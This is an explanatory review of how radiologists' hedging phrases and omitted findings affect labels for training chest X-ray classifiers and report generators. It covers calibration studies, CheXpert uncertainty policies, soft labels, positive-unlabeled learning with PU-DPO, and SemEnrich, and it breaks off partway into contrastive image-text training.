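| Phrase | Probability that the finding is present |
|---|---|
| consistent with | above 90% |
| suspicious for, probable | about 75% |
| possible | about 50% |
| less likely | about 25% |
| unlikely | below 10% |

The scale has no entry for "cannot exclude". Taken literally, the phrase applies equally to a finding with a 60% probability and one with a 2% probability.

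Radiologists don't agree on which phrases convey which level of certainty. *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) surveyed 142 of them about sixteen phrases and six levels of certainty. About half chose "may represent" for an intermediate likelihood, and 31% chose "most likely" for a high one. Agreement was 0.217 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

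Evidence is mixed on whether referring doctors read the phrases differently from radiologists. The ACR slides cite a 2003 survey in which radiologists and referring clinicians agreed poorly on how to rank twelve terms, though they note that ranking so many terms consistently is hard. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer center, individual answers varied widely, but the two groups' averages were close for many terms. Radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average score of 7.8, and referring physicians gave it 7.59.

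People agree more when they only have to say which of two phrases is more certain. Rabaey and colleagues asked two radiologists and four other physicians to do this for 50 pairs of phrases, shown with example sentences. Agreement among the six was 0.72, compared with the 0.217 above, which was measured on a similar scale. So readers seem to agree fairly well on how phrases rank, even when they differ on the exact probability a phrase conveys.

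None of these surveys tested whether the finding was present. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) did, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Each patient had both examinations within 12 hours, and the more detailed CT served as the reference. Radiologists are well calibrated if, for example, the CT confirms 75% of the findings they describe with a phrase that means a 75% chance.

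Radiologists were underconfident with phrases such as "possibly", where the finding was present more often than the phrase implies, and overconfident with "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection, and individual radiologists differed in their calibration and favorite phrases. These results are limited because patients who need a CT within hours of an X-ray are not typical, the probabilities for each phrase came from a survey of radiologists, and a language model extracted the findings from both sets of reports, with 91% accuracy on a hand-checked sample of CT reports.

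### Five policies for uncertain labels

Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of training on the uncertain labels in CheXpert. The choice affects a lot of data. Consolidation, for example, is labeled uncertain in 12.8% of the training studies and present in only 6.8%. For pneumonia, the figures are 8.3% and 2.4%.

Let $p$ be the classifier's predicted probability that a finding is present. For a definite label $y$, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent, the training loss is the binary cross-entropy

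$$\ell(y,p) = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

This loss is small when $p$ is close to the label, so training pushes $p$ toward 1 for present findings and toward 0 for absent ones. The policies differ in the loss they assign to an uncertain label. The last column gives that loss for an image of "possible atelectasis" to which the classifier assigns $p = 0.7$.

| Policy | Loss for one uncertain example | Value at $p = 0.7$ |
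|---|---|---|
| Ignore | $0$ | 0 |
| Treat as absent | $-\log(1-p)$ | 1.20 |
| Treat as present | $-\log p$ | 0.36 |
| Self-training | $-[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,]$ | 0.53, if $q = 0.8$ |
| Separate class | $-\log p_u$ | 0.69, if $p_u = 0.5$ |

For self-training, Irvin and colleagues first trained a classifier that ignored the uncertain labels. They then replaced each uncertain label with that classifier's prediction $q$ and trained on the result. The loss is lowest when $p = q$.

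When uncertain findings have their own class, the classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to 1 for each finding, $p_1$ for present, $p_0$ for absent and $p_u$ for uncertain. Training on an uncertain example raises $p_u$. At test time, the classifier drops $p_u$ and outputs $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$ as the probability that the finding is present.

Irvin and colleagues trained the same type of network under each policy and tested it on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. These are the AUROC scores, with the best for each finding in bold:

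| Policy | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Treat as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Treat as present | **0.858** | 0.832 | 0.899 | **0.941** | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | **0.939** | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Separate class | 0.821 | **0.854** | 0.937 | 0.928 | **0.936** |

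No policy is best for all five findings. Averaged over the five, every policy scores between 0.889 and 0.895, so the choice matters for particular findings but hardly at all overall. With only 200 studies, the difference between the best and worst policy was statistically significant for just two findings, atelectasis and an enlarged heart.

For atelectasis, treating hedged findings as present works best. Irvin and colleagues suggest that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean that atelectasis is the most likely explanation for what they see. This fits the later CT comparison, in which radiologists were underconfident about atelectasis. The policy may also have done better because the radiologists who labeled the test set could answer "uncertain likely", which counted as present.

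Treating hedged findings as present scored worst for consolidation, although consolidation and atelectasis often share a hedge. The phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" is very common, and the labeler marks both as uncertain. When radiologists reviewed the images, they often decided that such cases were atelectasis and not consolidation, so treating both as present often mislabels consolidation. In Irvin and colleagues' table, treating hedges as absent ranks fourth of five for consolidation, within 0.01 of the top score, although their text says it was best.

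An enlarged heart is different because many of its uncertain labels don't favor either presence or absence. Some come from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". Others come from phrases about change, such as "stable cardiac contours", which don't indicate whether the heart is enlarged. Calling them all present or all absent would mislabel many of them, and ignoring them removes the borderline hearts that are most useful for training a classifier. A separate class keeps these images in the training data without labeling them present or absent.

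Irvin and colleagues also estimated how good the report labels would be if someone resolved every hedge correctly. On a further 500 studies, even these ideal labels were no better than the trained classifier for four of the five findings (all but atelectasis). Hedges are therefore only one source of error in report labels.

### Soft labels

All five policies treat "most likely atelectasis" and "atelectasis less likely" as the same uncertain label. Soft labels keep the difference by giving each phrase a different target between 0 and 1. The loss is the same as for self-training, except that $q$ comes from the text of the report. A soft label of 0.5 pulls the prediction toward 0.5, so it is not equivalent to ignoring the example.

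In *Learning to estimate label uncertainty for automatic radiology report parsing*, Olatunji and Yao (2019) trained a neural network on about 900,000 reports that a rule-based program had labeled as normal or abnormal. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which they proposed using as a soft label. But this score reflects how confidently the network predicts the program's label. If the program always labels "possible pneumonia" as abnormal, the network may learn to give it a score near 1, even though the radiologist was unsure.

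Rabaey and colleagues instead tried to measure the radiologist's doubt:

1. A language model extracted the hedges from 2,066 pairs of a finding and a sentence that hedged it. This produced a list of 42 common phrases.
2. Four language models repeatedly compared two sentences containing different phrases and chose the one that expressed more certainty.
3. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, converted the results into a score $\mu$ for each phrase, as if the phrases were players.
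4. The language models compared each of the 2,066 hedged sentences with phrases from this ranking, which gave the sentence its own score. The same phrase can therefore get different scores in different contexts.
5. A formula converted the score into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089\,(\mu-24.89)}}$$

Two radiologists set the fixed points for this formula by reading examples of the lowest-ranked phrase, "less likely", and the highest-ranked, "most likely". On average, they assigned them probabilities of 0.17 and 0.84. A sentence with a score of 30 gets a probability of about 0.61.

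The average over all hedged findings was 0.459, so a hedge alone is weak evidence either way. Atelectasis averaged 0.536, consolidation 0.447 and pneumonia 0.423. Irvin and colleagues found the same order for atelectasis and consolidation, but the gap between the two averages is small compared with the range within each finding. Individual hedges about atelectasis ranged from 0.145 to 0.876, and applying a single policy to all of them loses that information.

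Wang and colleagues represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, since "likely" may mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another. This is useful for measuring calibration, but it would not change training with the loss above, because that loss is linear in $q$ and so depends only on the distribution's average.

Neither Olatunji and Yao nor Rabaey and colleagues trained an image classifier on their soft labels, so their results don't show whether soft labels would beat the simpler policies.

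### Hedges in generated reports

Standard training rewards a report-writing model for predicting the next word of a radiologist's report, so it learns to write "possible" where radiologists did for similar images. If the model and the radiologists struggle with the same images, its hedges will also mark its own likely errors. But a model can misread an image that any radiologist would find easy, and those reports don't teach it to hedge there. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* that earlier work on uncertainty phrasing reproduces how radiologists express confidence and does not target the model's own uncertainty.

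The clearest evidence that a model's hedges follow its training text comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and look again at part of the X-ray when it was unsure. For one stage of training, they had a language model rewrite sentences in about 1,300 reasoning examples so that each contained a hedge from a fixed list. Afterward, the trained model used "appears" 4.34 times per 1,000 words, compared with 2.03 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 2.17 times, compared with 0.49.

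Chen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training reinforces the highest-scoring ones. The scores covered format, clinical accuracy, coherence and whether the model looked at the right region. None directly rewarded hedging, yet "appears" rose to 8.11 per 1,000 words and "suggestive of" to 4.74. They don't specify whether these counts include the model's reasoning as well as its report. If they do, that could account for part of the increase.

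The model's second looks indirectly test whether its doubts were in the right places. Before reinforcement learning, it looked again in 25.5% of all test cases and in 25.6% of the cases that Chen and colleagues counted as needing it, which is no better than chance. Reinforcement learning raised the rate in the cases counted as needing it to 64.3%. It also raised the overall rate, but the paper gives that as 51.6% in one place and 74.5% in another, so it's unclear how much the targeting improved. In an example the paper presents as a success, the model's reasoning describes a mass that "appears to be consistent with a tumor", although the radiologist's report mentions no mass.

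Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how appropriately the model hedged in 50 cases. The average was 2.38 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 2.56 after, a difference within the margin of error. They gave GPT-4o the radiologist's report but not the image.

A direct test would be to collect a generator's findings, sort them into "possible", "likely" and unhedged, and compare how often each group is wrong according to image labels. None of these studies did this, and it is unclear whether anyone has, so we don't know whether a generated "possible atelectasis" is more likely to be wrong than a generated "atelectasis".

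Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured confidence in numbers instead of words. They asked MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, to write a report and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. An automated metric scored each report's correctness from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the radiologist's. On that scale, confidence and correctness differed by an average of 0.642. Correctness averaged only 0.257, so the model's confidence must have averaged around 0.9.

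Ratings for individual sentences were hardly more informative. The radiologist's report supported 44.7% of the sentences that MedGemma rated 10, compared with 42.5% of all its sentences.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues then trained the model with the reward

$$R = \lambda\left[\,s\log \hat p + (1-s)\log(1-\hat p)\,\right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the confidence, $s$ is the correctness score and $\lambda$ is a constant. This is the soft-label loss with the sign reversed, but the target is now the correctness of the model's own report. The gap fell from 0.642 to 0.106. In a version that rated each sentence, the radiologist's report supported 56.0% of the sentences with a confidence of at least 8, compared with 42.1% of all sentences. The training applied only to the confidence ratings, so it did not teach the model when to write "possible" in the report itself.

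Models can match their hedging to a measure of uncertainty if they receive one. In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026), a model wrote reports on ten brain MRI cases, with or without calibrated uncertainty intervals in its prompt. A radiologist who didn't know which prompt the model had received rated how well the hedges matched the intervals. The average rating was 4.6 out of 5 with the intervals in the prompt and 2.1 without them. The test was very small, and it measured agreement with the intervals, not with actual errors.

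Hedges can also change when a language model rewrites a report, for example to prepare training data or explain the results to a patient. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, half of which contained a marker of uncertainty. Depending on the model, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original. Across this and other rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

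Models changed the certainty of more sentences when they paraphrased them repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. The five models tested are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may preserve hedges better.

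## Findings that are visible but left out of the report

The invented report doesn't mention the patient's mildly enlarged heart, so a labeler should leave that finding blank. But researchers usually convert blanks to "absent" before training, and an image classifier trained on that label would learn to treat this patient's heart as normal in size.

A label taken from a report can be wrong for two reasons. The labeler may misread the report, or the report may leave out something visible in the image. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, call the second problem omission noise. Better labelers fix only the first problem, and someone has to look at the images to measure the second.

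### Early checks against the images

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. Its developers used a program to extract the labels from reports and expected them to be more than 90% accurate. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked this in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) by looking at 50 images for each label. The check used a permissive rule, which accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter rule closer to clinical practice.

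| Label | Correct according to report text | Correct on the image, permissive rule | Correct on the image, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The gap between the columns is approximate. The developers measured accuracy against text on a different collection, OpenI. A single radiologist judged the images, which had lost detail when the developers shrank them.

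Some of the errors came from misreading the text. Of the images labeled "emphysema", 86% showed air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) rather than the lung disease. Other labels were true of the patient, but the findings were hard to see in the image. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a chest drain, often in a patient whose lung had already re-expanded. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were correct.

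Most of these figures can't be used to measure omissions, because Oakden-Rayner checked only whether the labels given were correct, not whether any were missing. The exception is the figure for the "normal" label. Even under the permissive rule, 24% of the images with this label were not normal. Some of their reports may have mentioned an abnormality that isn't on the dataset's list, so omissions may not account for all of the 24%.

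Oakden-Rayner gives two reasons why radiologists leave out visible findings. The clinician may already know about them, as when the radiologist writes only "no change compared to previous". Or the radiologist may decide that a finding is irrelevant to the clinician.

The same paper shows that this problem can arise even when labels don't come from written reports. MURA is a collection of arm and hand X-rays from Stanford, where radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal while reading it. Oakden-Rayner relabeled 714 images and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. Members of the Stanford team said privately that many of the radiologists took "normal" to mean "normal for age". Those radiologists marked as abnormal what they considered worth flagging, which often didn't include worn joints in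 older patients.

### Report labels against image labels

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared images with their reports more directly, using 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labeled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote became the image label. Another radiologist labeled the impression of each report by hand, which ruled out errors from automatic labeling.

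The two sets of labels agreed poorly. With the image labels taken as correct, the report labels had an average F1 of 0.470 if every uncertain label counted as wrong and 0.561 if every one counted as right. The table shows the disagreements for five findings, with blanks counted as absent.

| Finding | Present on the image | Present on the image, absent in the report label | Absent on the image, present in the report label |
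|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 |
| Pneumothorax | fewer than 50 | 1 | 13 |

Two-thirds of the enlarged hearts are missing from the report labels. Many of the patients with enlarged hearts were in intensive care, where they had repeated X-rays, and radiologists reading those X-rays often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In other cases, the radiologist described the heart in the findings section but not in the impression, which was the only part that the radiologist labeling the report saw.

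Software errors hardly affect the count for enlarged hearts. Kobayashi and colleagues used labels that CheXbert had extracted from the reports of the same 500 studies. The label was blank for 102 of the 151 enlarged hearts, compared with 101 labeled negative when a radiologist read the reports.

For pleural effusion and edema, most disagreements are cases where the report mentions the finding and the image label does not. A radiologist who has seen yesterday's image may write "decreased pulmonary edema" or describe a trace of remaining fluid, while someone who sees only today's image may not notice any. The image labels are therefore an imperfect ground truth, because the radiologists who assigned them had less information than the one who wrote the report.

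The largest disagreement in the study comes from a difference in instructions. In 223 cases, "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a category that includes an enlarged heart, was marked present in the image labels but absent in the report labels. The radiologists labeling reports had to leave a broad category blank after marking a narrower one as present, a rule that the radiologists labeling images did not have.

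Testing a model on report labels can hide all of this, because a model that reproduces the omissions scores well. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes published evaluations for relying on such tests. It also reports tests of networks trained on one public dataset and applied to others, in which one network's AUROC fell from 0.879 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.501 on CheXpert. Different reporting habits are unlikely to explain a fall to the level of guessing. A network that Jain and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR reached 0.883 on the 500 CheXpert studies, measured against image labels.

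### VisualCheXbert

Jain and colleagues then built a labeler that predicts from the report what radiologists would see in the image:

1. They trained an image classifier on CheXpert.
2. They ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images, which gave a probability for each of 14 categories.
3. They trained a BERT model to predict these probabilities from the impression alone.
4. They used the image labels of the 500 CheXpert studies to fit a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that turns BERT's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each category. To test each study, they fitted this model on the other 499.

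The resulting labeler, VisualCheXbert, reached an average F1 of 0.68 against the image labels, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler. Its labels also matched the image labels better than those of the radiologist who had read the reports, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1, depending on how uncertain labels were counted.

VisualCheXbert can do better than a careful reader because it guesses unmentioned findings from mentioned ones. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the radiologist's report labels. If a report described edema, the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image were 2.1 times as high. If it described atelectasis, the odds of tubes or other devices were 0.28 times as high. Patients with such devices are often in intensive care, where radiologists tend not to comment on atelectasis.

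Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the image classifier, since logistic regression applied directly to the CheXpert labeler's output reached 0.65. Much of the gain also comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose by 0.53 and the instructions had caused most of the disagreement. Without that category, the average gain falls from 0.14 to about 0.08.

F1 for an enlarged heart rose from 0.46 to 0.62. But VisualCheXbert takes only text as input, so two patients with the same impression always get the same label, even if only one has an enlarged heart. The image classifier in the first step had also learned from report labels with the same kind of omissions.

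### How often radiologists leave findings out

The 500 studies can't show how often a whole report omits a finding, because their labels came from the impression section. Kobayashi and colleagues checked both the findings section and the impression. They selected 332 CheXpert images, balanced by age, sex and whether the report described an effusion. Radiologists rated each finding on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present", and the analysis used the ratings of two of them. A finding counted as present if either of those two rated it probably or definitely present.

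| Finding | Seen by a reader but not mentioned in the report | Seen by a reader, among reports that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The two columns show the same omissions as percentages of different totals. Reports omit an enlarged heart 43.8% of the time, while a heart whose size isn't mentioned in the report is enlarged 7.2% of the time. Researchers who want to treat a blank as "absent" need the second number.

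The "either reader" rule raises both rates. Suppose each reader wrongly sees an enlarged heart in 3% of normal images, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would flag about 6% of normal images, which would be 11 or 12 of the 195 silent reports even if none of them omitted a real case. The rule also counts borderline hearts that only one reader considered enlarged, which a reporting radiologist is most likely to leave out.

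The sample is small too, so the 95% confidence interval for 14 of 32 runs from about 28% to 61%. The study is good evidence that full reports omit visible findings, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they do.

### Positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled learning is a set of methods for training on data in which some positive cases have a label and all other cases have none. In a radiology report, a finding the radiologist describes as present is a labeled positive. Any other finding is unlabeled, and the patient may or may not have it.

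Let $a$ be the share of patients who have the finding and $c$ the share of those patients whose reports mention it. Suppose $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.6$. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have an enlarged heart. The reports mention 180 of these and omit 120. Together with the 700 patients whose hearts are normal, that leaves 820 silent reports, of which 120, or 14.6%, hide an enlarged heart. In general, the hidden share is

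$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{a(1-c)}{1-ac}$$

In the 500 CheXpert studies, 151 patients had an enlarged heart and the finding was blank for 102 of them, so $a = 0.302$, $c = 0.325$ and the hidden share is about 23%. The Columbia readings gave 7.2%. The hidden share evidently depends a lot on the patients and on which parts of the report researchers use, so a figure from one dataset may not apply to another.

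This calculation counts reports that explicitly deny an enlarged heart as if they didn't mention heart size. If radiologists had written "heart size is normal" for 400 of the 700 patients with normal hearts, only 420 reports would leave heart size out, and 29% of those would be for patients with enlarged hearts. Standard positive-unlabeled learning discards the information in those 400 denials. Other methods treat denials as definite negatives and give less weight to reports that don't mention the finding.

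The usual assumption is that omission is random, meaning that every patient with the finding has the same chance $c$ of a mention, whatever the image looks like. If $p(x)$ is the true probability that image $x$ shows the finding, then

$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid x) = c\,p(x)$$

A classifier trained to treat unmentioned findings as absent learns the left side of this equation. With $c = 0.6$, it gives an image with an 80% chance of an enlarged heart a score of 48%. Random omission doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC barely changes. But with a 50% cutoff, the classifier labels this image negative. A model that writes reports has the same problem because it must decide whether to mention the finding.

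### The corrected loss

With complete labels, training would minimize the average loss

$$R = a\,E_{\text{pos}}[-\log p] + (1-a)\,E_{\text{neg}}[-\log(1-p)]$$

where $p$ is now the model's prediction, $E_{\text{pos}}$ is the average over patients with the finding and $E_{\text{neg}}$ the average over patients without it. We can't compute the second term, because the silent reports mix both groups. But we can compute the average over all patients, which is

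$$E_{\text{all}}[-\log(1-p)] = a\,E_{\text{pos}}[-\log(1-p)] + (1-a)\,E_{\text{neg}}[-\log(1-p)]$$

Solving this for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$R = a\,E_{\text{pos}}[-\log p] + E_{\text{all}}[-\log(1-p)] - a\,E_{\text{pos}}[-\log(1-p)]$$

This version requires a value for $a$ and a sample of patients with the finding, but no confirmed negatives. If omission is random, the patients whose reports mention the finding can serve as that sample.

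Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for every enlarged heart and 0.1 for every normal one, with $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.6$ as before. Its true loss is 0.141. Treating unmentioned findings as absent gives 0.307, because the model gets a large penalty for each of the 120 enlarged hearts that the reports omit. The corrected formula gives 0.141 again.

### PU-DPO

Kobayashi and colleagues adapted this correction to models that write reports. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one of them marked as better. Let $t^+$ be a report that mentions a finding and $t^-$ the same report without it. The model's preference for $t^+$ is

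$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(t^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(t^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(t^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(t^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. PU-DPO puts this $p$ into the corrected loss. Since $\log p - \log(1-p) = z$, the result simplifies to

$$R = E_{\text{all}}[-\log(1-p)] - a\,E_{\text{pos}}[z]$$

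The first term pushes the model toward leaving the finding out for every image. The second term uses the patients whose reports mention the finding to push the model back toward mentioning it, and $a$ sets the strength of that push.

To make the pairs, Kobayashi and colleagues had the model write a report for each image. A larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B, used the radiologist's report to correct the draft's statements about one finding. It then wrote one version that described the finding and one that didn't mention it, with instructions to leave unrelated sentences unchanged.

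For the invented patient, one version might include "Mild enlargement of the heart" while the other doesn't mention heart size. The first is correct, but ordinary DPO would treat the second as better because the radiologist's report doesn't mention the enlargement. PU-DPO allows for the chance that the radiologist left the finding out.

The version without the finding also omits statements of absence such as "no pleural effusion". The pairs therefore teach the model when to mention a finding or leave it out, but not when to write that it is absent.

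A radiologist reviewed 70 pairs and considered nearly all of them usable. But in the 20 pairs where the original report described the finding as present, only 14 of the preferred versions were clearly correct. According to the radiologist's notes, the other six carried over overstated certainty from the original reports.

### Results with artificial omissions

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested PU-DPO on CheXpert images known to show or not show the finding. They deleted the finding from a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports, then trained MedGemma on the resulting reports. The table shows sensitivity on 5,000 test images per finding.

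| Mentions deleted | Pleural effusion, DPO | Pleural effusion, PU-DPO | Enlarged heart, DPO | Enlarged heart, PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO's sensitivity stayed about level, while ordinary DPO's fell, though not steadily for effusion. A third method, Dr-DPO, designed to tolerate any kind of wrong preference, fell to 0.63 for effusion and 0.69 for the heart at 30%. It has no information about how many positives are hidden.

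These conditions favor PU-DPO because the deletions were random by design and the method received the correct value of $a$, 0.5. In a further test on effusion with 20% of mentions deleted, setting $a$ to 0.4 reduced sensitivity to 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. F1 was higher with 0.6 than with the correct value, so $a$ also controls how readily the model mentions a finding. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend a slightly high estimate based on this test, but describe a low one as the safe choice for real data.

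### Results on real reports

On real reports, nobody knows $a$ in advance. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the hidden share by training a classifier to separate images whose reports mention a finding from all other images. For example, 50% of the mentioned cases might score above some high cutoff, but only 5% of the others. If hidden cases look like mentioned ones, at most 10% of the others can be hidden cases. They searched for the cutoff that gives the lowest such limit. For a mildly enlarged heart, the estimated hidden share was 8.9% in CheXpert and 15.5% in MIMIC-CXR.

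They then trained three models on each dataset. PU-DPO had a higher F1 than ordinary DPO in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and finding, and tied in the other. The average gain was 0.017 and the largest was 0.053. For LLaVA-Rad on CheXpert, sensitivity rose from 0.773 to 0.793 but specificity fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

This test used only findings that the reports had described as present or absent, so it didn't measure whether the models found what radiologists had omitted. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the radiologists' reports, lowered sensitivity for the three findings in all six combinations of model and dataset. For MedGemma on CheXpert, sensitivity fell from 0.816 to 0.658, although the wording became much closer to that of the radiologists. We would expect this drop if the model had learned to omit findings, but fine-tuning can change a model in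 other ways too.

Kobayashi and colleagues returned to the 500 CheXpert studies with image labels to count how often each model mentioned a finding that was visible on the image but missing from the original report. PU-DPO clearly improved on ordinary DPO for atelectasis, but with so few studies, they could not conclude that it was consistently better across all measures.

PU-DPO did not recover more enlarged hearts than ordinary DPO, although radiologists omitted this finding most often. This is probably because the omissions weren't random. Kobayashi and colleagues used MedGemma's numerical summaries of the images to compare cases where radiologists mentioned a finding with cases where they left it out. The two groups differed significantly for an enlarged heart ($p = 0.016$) but not for atelectasis ($p = 0.979$) or pleural effusion ($p = 0.940$). The effusion result is weak evidence of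 random omission because only 20 cases were unmentioned.

The corrected loss uses mentioned cases to represent all patients with the finding, so if radiologists mention obviously enlarged hearts and skip mild ones, the correction mainly teaches the model to report obvious ones. The mild cases remain among the reports that don't mention the finding, where training pushes the model to leave them out. The method also underestimates how often the finding is present but unmentioned, because mild cases rarely score above its high cutoff.

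Kobayashi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training on narrow categories such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a mildly enlarged heart), so they only had to assume that omissions were random within each category. But whether a radiologist mentions the heart also depends on the setting, such as intensive care, and these categories don't capture that.

### SemEnrich and missing normal sentences

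Radiologists also leave out normal observations. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *SemEnrich*, treat this as the main gap in the reports and fill it by adding normal sentences to the training text:

1. They split the findings sections into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings, such as "the trachea is midline" and "midline trachea".
2. A language model read one random sentence from each group and labeled the whole group as normal or abnormal.
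3. They treated two groups as compatible if sentences from both appeared together in at least three reports and the combination wasn't extremely rare.
4. For each report, they added one sentence from each of as many normal groups as possible, provided that every group was compatible with all the others and with the original text.

In one example, the original report describes a suspected mass and disease in the right lung. Without using the patient's image, the method adds sentences stating that the bones of the chest are intact and that lung volumes are normal.

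Gulluk and Gevaert trained five language models on ReXGradient-160K with and without the added sentences and left the test reports unchanged. One measure, CheXbert-F1, compares the labels CheXbert assigns to the generated and original reports. Averaged over the models, it rose from 36.03 to 36.90 for 14 categories. In a version with five categories, it rose from 20.95 to 22.06, which is the 5.30% relative gain given in the abstract, but scores on this version varied by several points between training runs. RadGraph-F1, which compares clinical terms and the relations between them, improved more clearly, from 25.72 to 27.64.

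The gains were larger on MIMIC-CXR. With 20,000 training reports and one language model, CheXbert-F1 rose from 52.70 to 55.80 and RadGraph-F1 from 22.69 to 25.28. The content of the added sentences also mattered. In the ReXGradient-160K experiments, adding the same number of random sentences lowered the average CheXbert-F1 to 28.16.

These measures reward agreement with radiologists' reports, which contain many sentences describing normal findings. A model that writes more of these sentences will match the reports more often, whether or not it has used the part of the image each sentence describes.

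The most common addition to the MIMIC-CXR reports was "normal heart size", added to 22.0% of them. "No osseous abnormalities" (no bone abnormalities) was added to 21.8% and "no pneumothorax" to 11.0%. In the invented report, "normal heart size" would be false because the heart is mildly enlarged. A model trained on the report with that addition would learn to describe a mildly enlarged heart as normal, rather than just leave it out.

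Gulluk and Gevaert estimate that only 0.22% of the added sentences describe something abnormal. But they had a language model label the sentences and did not check any of them against the images, so "normal heart size" counts as normal even for a patient whose heart is enlarged. They acknowledge that no expert verified the additions for individual patients.

The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of the number of false additions. Adding the sentence to 22% of 20,000 reports makes 4,400 additions. If 7.2% of these patients had an enlarged heart, as in the Columbia study, about 320 of the additions would be false. At the 23% rate from the 500 CheXpert studies, about 1,000 would be false. Both rates come from other hospitals, and the compatibility rule may exclude some of these patients. It probably doesn't exclude many, since a few reports that combine a disease with a normal heart can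 be enough to make the two compatible.

Most of the added sentences saying the heart is normal are probably true, but the false ones would mostly concern patients with mild enlargement, which models already tend to miss. The risk is much lower for "no pneumothorax". In Jain and colleagues' comparison of 500 studies, only one had a pneumothorax that was visible on the image but missing from the report label, compared with 101 for an enlarged heart. It would be safer to add sentences like these only for findings that radiologists rarely leave out when they are present, and to have a radiologist check a few hundred of the images first.

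## How shared negative sentences mislead image-text matching

Contrastive training uses reports without first turning them into labels, which avoids a labeler's errors. The model learns to match each image in a batch with its own report. But a sentence like "No pleural effusion" may be true of most patients in the batch, and training treats it as the wrong text for every image except the one whose report it came from.

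### The contrastive loss

*Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of training for medical images. CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images and their captions, uses a simplified version of the same method.

One neural network, the image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each text. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists divided by a constant called the temperature. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the model's probability that text $j$ belongs to image $i$ is

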